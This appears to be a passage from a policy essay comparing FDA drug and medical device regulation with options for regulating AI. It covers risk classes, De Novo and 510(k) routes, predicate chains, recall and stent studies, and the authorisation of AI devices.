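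Some AI systems would be easier to test than drugs. An employer with 1,000 vacancies could use the ranker for a random half of them and learn within months whether older applicants got fewer interviews. But the result might not hold for an employer whose recruiters read more of the list. A trial could also easily miss the worst risks of a frontier model, which fall mostly on people who never took part.

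Frequent updates would make a system like accelerated approval harder to run for AI. If a confirming study took a year and the developer changed models every six months, the study would describe a product that nobody was using any more.

Drug regulators also judge a medicine for particular uses. The 3,400 older drugs had about five approved uses each, and 30 expert panels needed three years to review them. Nobody could list every use of a general-purpose chatbot, let alone run a trial for each. The FDA doesn't fully control how drugs are used either, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes. But a doctor has medical training and can examine the patient, while a recruiter who pastes fifty CVs into a chatbot may not know how well it ranks people.

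## Medical devices, where a new type of product starts in the highest risk class

American law usually places much the same burden of proof on all new drugs, but it sorts medical devices into three risk classes and varies the burden by class. A new type of device starts in the highest class. Its maker can argue for a lower one, and if the maker succeeds, the decision also covers later devices of the same type.

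### The three classes and the default

Congress gave the FDA authority over devices in 1976, after several had harmed patients. One of them, a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield, had injured several thousand women.

Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, whose makers generally only have to register their facilities. Class II covers moderate-risk products, such as pumps that deliver medicine into a vein. Their makers usually need FDA clearance and may have to follow "special controls", rules for that type of device such as a particular test or warning label. Class III covers devices such as pacemakers, which generally need premarket approval based on clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms, whose FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for a device cleared through the usual Class II route and $75 million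 for one with premarket approval.

A device is of a new type if nothing equivalent was on the market before the 1976 law and the FDA has not since put its type in Class I or II. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021), such devices go into Class III automatically, "regardless of the level of risk they pose", so even a harmless new device starts in the same class as a pacemaker.

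This default is stricter than the test the FDA applies when it classifies a device on its merits. Under that test, set out in the Federal Register's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), the FDA puts a device in Class III for missing information only if the device supports life, is important for preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk.

In 1997 Congress created the De Novo route so that companies and the FDA would not waste resources on full approval for devices that didn't need it. The maker must describe the device's probable risks, propose a way to control each one, and show that these controls give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The maker therefore bears the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency will generally refuse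 a request if the data don't settle whether the controls are adequate. The device then stays in Class III, and the maker can't sell it unless it gets full approval or makes a successful case for a lower class.

If the maker succeeds, the FDA writes a regulation for the whole type of device and publishes any special controls. The device also becomes a "predicate", an existing product that later makers can compare their own with. By contrast, a provider that uses the EU's exemption for listed AI systems exempts only its own system, and doesn't have to ask anyone first.

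### Similarity to an earlier device

Later makers can avoid the default highest-risk class through the 510(k) route by showing that their device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, explain that laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study are usually enough, and that a straightforward clearance can take only months.

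The maker still bears the burden of proof, but it has to prove that its device is similar to an earlier one, called the predicate. Similarity is good evidence of safety only if someone has tested the predicate well. Some predicates went on sale before 1976, when the FDA began reviewing devices before sale.

Each cleared device can be the predicate for the next, so small differences can add up. Suppose AI tools followed the same rules, and the CV formatter was placed in a low tier after thorough tests. A second maker could show that its searchable CV database is equivalent to the formatter. A third maker could add keyword sorting and cite the database as its predicate, and a fourth could sort by predicted fit and cite the third maker's tool. The fourth tool is a ranker, and nobody has compared it with the formatter. The FDA guards against this by refusing equivalence when a device has a new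 intended use, or new technology that raises different safety questions, but this works better against one large change than against several small ones.

Quality can also decline gradually along a chain without being detected. Suppose each maker's study is too small to detect a complication rate 10% higher than the predicate's. After five such steps, the rate could be 61% higher than the original (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). If every maker had to compare its device with the original, the undetected increase would stay at about 10%.

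The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) route was insufficient to assure safety. According to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, the FDA used this route to clear 228 devices in Class III, the highest risk class, between 2003 and 2007. It approved about 170 original applications for full premarket approval in the same years.

### The wait for pioneers

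The first maker of a new type of device often waits longer for approval than its competitors. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), Ariel Dora Stern studied 847 high-risk devices whose makers applied for premarket approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA had divided them into 249 product codes, narrow categories such as drug-eluting stents (mesh tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine). The first device in a code took 7.2 months (34%) longer to win approval than the first competitor to apply after that device was approved. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same delay. For drugs, Stern found that later entrants waited slightly longer than earlier ones.

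Stern estimated that the delay cost a pioneer at least $6.7 million in tied-up capital, about 7% of the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Among makers of heart devices, firms short of money made up a 25–52% smaller share of pioneers than of followers. A long and uncertain wait is harder for such firms to survive, though they may also avoid new categories for other reasons.

The delay seemed to come from the classification process rather than from new technology. The FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. When it later created new codes for modified designs, the first device in each code was still delayed, although reviewers knew the basic technology. Across 183 heart devices, being first in a code added about 5.3 months, while being the first of a broader technological kind made no measurable difference. The Washington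 Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy* quotes Stern as saying there is "something in the classification process that matters".

Uncertainty about what to submit may be part of the explanation. After the FDA published its criteria for nine kinds of device, approval times fell by about 6.1 months, or 40%. But only 15 of the 64 devices in the main cases came after the criteria. By then the FDA had approved several of each kind, so experience could explain some of the improvement.

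Stern's data omit makers that gave up before approval, and they don't show whether the longer reviews made devices safer. They also cover only products that needed full approval, whereas competitors of a De Novo pioneer can use the quicker 510(k) route. For AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, the median review took 372 days through De Novo and 151 days through 510(k).

### Recalls

Critics of the 510(k) route often cite recalls. The same review describes a study of 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that could have caused death or serious harm. Eighty of the devices had been cleared through 510(k), and 13 of those 80 were in Class III.

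*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017 and found that 97% of those recalled had come through 510(k). But devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the risk of recall of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the risk of a recall in the most dangerous category.

Neither figure shows which route is safer. The 510(k) route accounts for most recalls largely because it accounts for most devices. Devices with premarket approval are inherently more dangerous, since a fault in a pacemaker is more likely to kill someone than a fault in a thermometer. A better test would follow the same types of device before and after their class changes.

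### Moving device types to a lower class

Rogers compares device types that the FDA moved to a lower risk class with similar types that it did not move. Twelve types went from Class III to Class II, including some soft contact lenses, and 56 went from Class II to Class I after 1996.

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents | More than doubled, from 8 a year per type | Up 62%, but uncertain |
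| New firms | Up 600%, from 0.1 a year per type | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Hospitalisations | Possible increase | Down 61–71% |

The 600% increase means that a typical device type went from attracting one new firm a decade to about seven. The least experienced firms increased their submissions most, which supports the argument that high burdens favour established companies. The fall in prices is less certain, because it covers only 15 device types and Rogers used a language model to match them to medical procedures. When human coders did the matching, the fall was about 13%.

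The safety results for moves from Class III to II are unclear. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) described an increase in hospitalisations but no change in deaths. The increase is not statistically significant in the 2025 version of the study. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, called the results of an earlier draft mixed and "somewhat noisy". More hospitalisations could also mean that more patients were using the devices, and Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to procedure numbers.

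The improvement in safety after moves from Class II to Class I is more surprising, and Rogers attributes it mainly to liability. In the 1990s, makers of many Class II devices could use FDA clearance as a defence when patients sued, and they lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most among large firms, which could afford to pay damages. For a later group of devices, makers had already lost the defence before the move, and safety did not change. These results support Thierer's preference for remedies after harm, at least where patients can trace an injury to a device.

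The FDA chose to move device types whose risks it thought lighter rules could control, so the results don't show what would happen if a regulator lowered the class of devices picked at random, or of something new. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to II makes devices less safe unless the type is at least about 30 years old, and that for a move from Class II to I the age is about 63 years. Both ages are rough, and the first in particular rests on few device types. The explanation, which is more useful for AI than the ages, is that lighter rules are safer once makers and regulators know how a product fails. They may never learn this about a ranker whose maker keeps replacing the model.

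### Stents in the United States and Europe

Grennan and Town compared sales of stents for the heart's arteries at 372 American and 416 European hospitals from 2004 to 2013. The US and the EU both put stents in their highest risk class but required different evidence. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial. In the EU, private certification bodies checked safety and performance, and smaller trials were usually enough.

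European doctors had more choice, with an average of 39 stents on the market compared with 11 in the United States. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months later on average. But Americans had better evidence, since among products with published trials, the median product had trials with 1,313 patients before entering the US market and 280 before entering the European one.

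Grennan and Town tested whether doctors valued the extra evidence by looking at stents already on sale in Europe. When a stent was also going through an American trial, European hospitals gradually used it more, and more steadily. Other stents showed neither pattern. Doctors seemed to learn practically nothing from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which outcomes. Gans's argument that society learns about a technology by using it therefore depends on someone collecting the results.

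In an economic model of stent regulation, the best policy required trials 16–17 months longer than the EU's, which was statistically indistinguishable from American policy. Longer European trials would have raised the total benefit to patients and manufacturers by about 4–6%, but by less than half as much once the model included what Europeans learned from American trials. If new stents had varied only half as much in quality, longer trials would have brought almost no benefit. A heavy burden of production is thus most useful when new products differ a lot in quality and buyers can't tell which are good.

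Stents may be an unusually favourable case for testing because heart specialists follow trial results closely, while employers may pay less attention to studies of recruitment software. The comparison also can't show what would happen without safety rules, since both systems had them. It leaves out any effect on early research. The EU has since tightened its device rules. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a November 2026 review, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested largely on self-reports until this year.

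### How the system handles medical AI

*FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (Laurent, 2026) reports that the FDA listed 1,614 AI-enabled devices on 5 September 2026, though the agency cautions that its list is incomplete. Nearly all the devices avoided the default of the highest risk class. Of the 1,430 devices on the list at the end of 2025, 1,376 (96%) had come through 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Of the 1,247 devices on an earlier list, 36 had used De Novo and 16 had premarket approval, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

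About a third of the AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024 relied on a predicate that did not use machine learning. This may be reasonable if both devices do the same job, such as measuring an organ on a scan. But a system that learned from one hospital's scans may fail on another's in ways that older software would not. RAPS (2025), a news service for regulatory specialists, reports that researchers studied the public evidence on 903 AI devices and concluded that it is hard to predict how the devices will perform over time and in wider use.

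The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, as of September, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI. Starting new types of product in the highest risk class may be one reason, but the list of authorised devices doesn't show how many makers applied and failed. People can also ask a general chatbot about their symptoms, and its developer may not need authorisation if it doesn't offer the chatbot for diagnosis or treatment, because the legal definition of a device depends on its intended use.

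A 2016 US statute excludes from device regulation certain software tools that advise health professionals, provided the tools don't analyse medical images and the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The maker is the first to decide whether its tool qualifies, so in this respect the American system resembles the EU's self-classification.

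The FDA also lets a maker of frequently updated devices submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. The agency issued final guidance on such plans in December 2024. IntuitionLabs, a technology company, reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025 included one. A recruitment regulator could similarly let the ranker's maker retrain its model as long as each version passed an agreed test for age and sex discrimination.

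### One rebuttal for a whole type

Firms may be able to afford a demanding standard of proof if the regulator decides once for a whole type of product. Suppose a convincing study of CV formatters costs €200,000, and 40 firms sell them. No firm that expects a profit of €40,000 would pay for the whole study. If the firms shared the cost, each would pay €5,000, plus perhaps €1,000 to show that its own formatter passes a standard test. The regulator would make one difficult decision instead of 40, so it could examine the evidence more carefully.

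The firms might not share the cost voluntarily, because each would prefer to let a competitor go first. Stern's findings suggest that publishing the required evidence in advance would reduce the disadvantage of going first. Legislators could also make later entrants help pay for the original study, much as REACH makes chemical companies share the cost of tests.

The drawback is that one mistake affects every product of the type. If the study missed a serious fault that all 40 formatters share, they would all be in the wrong tier. The regulator would then have to justify moving the type back up while the products stayed on sale. A law could reduce this risk by making the lower tier expire after a few years unless the firms supply new evidence, or by letting the regulator suspend it on reasonable suspicion.

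Deciding for a whole type also requires its members to be alike in the ways that matter for safety. Formatters are fairly suitable, since a regulator could test each new one against the same set of CVs. A fixed test would also avoid the chains of similarity that weaken the 510(k) route. Rankers are less suitable, because two products with the same description can treat older applicants quite differently. Frontier models are the least suitable, because a new model may have dangerous abilities that earlier models lacked, and evidence about those models can't rule them out.
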